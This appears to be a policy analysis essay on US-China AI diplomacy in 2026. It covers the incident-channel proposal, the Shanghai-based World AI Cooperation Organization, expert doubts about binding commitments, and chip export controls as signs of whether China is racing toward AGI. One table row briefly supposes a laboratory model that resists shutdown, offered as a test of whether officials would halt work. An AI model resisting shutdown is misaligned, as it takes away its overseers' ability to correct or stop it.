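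None of the measures in these accounts limits how capable a model may become or requires a laboratory to slow down. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September proposal for an incident channel. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said that month he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Two countries racing as fast as they could might agree to all of these measures, since each would want to hear about an accident in the other's laboratories.

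Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to take part. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in the earlier dialogue China seemed to treat AI talks much as it had treated climate talks, as one way to stabilise relations with Washington. The Americans saw them more as a way to manage risk. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's willingness to talk is therefore weak evidence of how much its leaders fear AGI.

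### An organisation based in Shanghai

China made a more formal commitment on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

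Ratification shows that China is willing to take on formal obligations on AI. But the organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and Xinhua's summary mentions no inspections, limits on training or duties for laboratories. China could support these aims while its companies pursued AGI as fast as they could. The agreement is better evidence that China wants influence over international AI rules. Sheehan thought this goal was only a "nice-to-have" when officials wrote the domestic rules.

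### Would Beijing make a strong promise, and keep it?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the two countries will eventually have to cooperate against dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. But he judges that Beijing is not very willing to make or keep strong international promises on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Little followed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which gives his view some support. But the Trump administration also contributed to the lack of progress, because it at first dismissed AI safety and did not want the talks.

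Sheehan also expected few concrete results. He doubted that either side would agree to hold back if the other did, or that they would use a hotline as soon as something went wrong.

Bureaucracy is another obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can endorse cooperation and still get only "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can test models, set thresholds and make sure others follow through. China's CAC has tested chatbots for years, but mostly for content. To check a promise about dangerous capabilities, its officials would need access to unreleased models and different skills.

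Those who see room for agreement mostly reply that it doesn't require trust. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Edelman says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue depends on mutual interest. Neither government wants criminals to use AI against its banks or power stations.

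Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. This concern resembles the American complaint that China would not restrain its companies.

The optimists and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to. McGuire doubts that China would accept strong commitments, while most of the optimists defend modest ones. Samm Sacks of New America, for instance, expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing information about incidents would be an important start. Sheehan wants technical experts to exchange fairly general information about how they test for dangerous capabilities. Even that carries some risk, because learning how to test for a capability can help a laboratory build it.

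The evidence from 2026 suggests that China will make promises that require little sacrifice. No agreement so far has required China to give up a capability it wanted, so its conduct does not yet show whether it would keep a promise to do so.

### Restraint or a shortage of chips?

A state that chooses to hold back may behave much like one that cannot get enough chips. Both will train smaller models, stay somewhat behind the leaders and talk about using AI rather than reaching AGI first.

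China's past conduct offers little clear evidence of whether it is racing. Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the most advanced American chips, and the state did not organise a push for AGI. But ChatGPT came out only a month after the United States imposed its export controls, so there was hardly any time when Chinese leaders had both free access to the best chips and an obvious reason to hurry. The best evidence since then is the unused H200 licences, because Beijing could have eased the chip shortage and largely chose not to. This suggests patience, but Beijing could be patient whether or not it wants AGI.

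Future conduct could tell us more:

| Situation | Conduct that would suggest restraint | Conduct that would suggest chips were the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips become good and plentiful | Officials let companies spread them across ordinary uses | Officials direct them to a few laboratories for very large training runs |
| Officials revise the AI rules | Laboratories must report or test dangerous models during training | The main duties still begin at public launch |
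| A leading laboratory finds that its new model resists shutdown | Officials halt the project even if it would put China ahead | Work continues, perhaps in secret |
| Washington offers a limit on capability that both sides can verify | Beijing accepts it when level or ahead | Beijing favours limits only while it is behind |

The timing of any agreement matters because a limit constrains the leading country much more than the one behind. If both sides promised not to go beyond today's best American models, Chinese companies could keep improving theirs for months before reaching the limit, while American companies would have to stop at once. A Chinese offer to make that promise, even if sincere, would therefore not prove that China was holding back.

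Rules for unreleased models would be better evidence that China is not racing, since they would hinder the work that could lead to AGI. They would still need to be enforced, and officials might use them mainly to learn which laboratory deserved more support. A decision to stop a promising project would be the most convincing evidence, although outsiders might never hear of it.

Even firm evidence of Chinese restraint might not end the race, since American companies also compete with one another.

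Orders for the H200 may soon provide another test of whether China is racing. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that companies could rent in data centres abroad. If the new limits work, Chinese laboratories will have fewer ways to make up for the chips their own regulators discourage them from buying. A rush of H200 orders would then suggest that Beijing had been patient only while its companies had alternatives. If orders stayed low as the gap with American models widened, it would be much harder to argue that China's leaders believe they are in a sprint.
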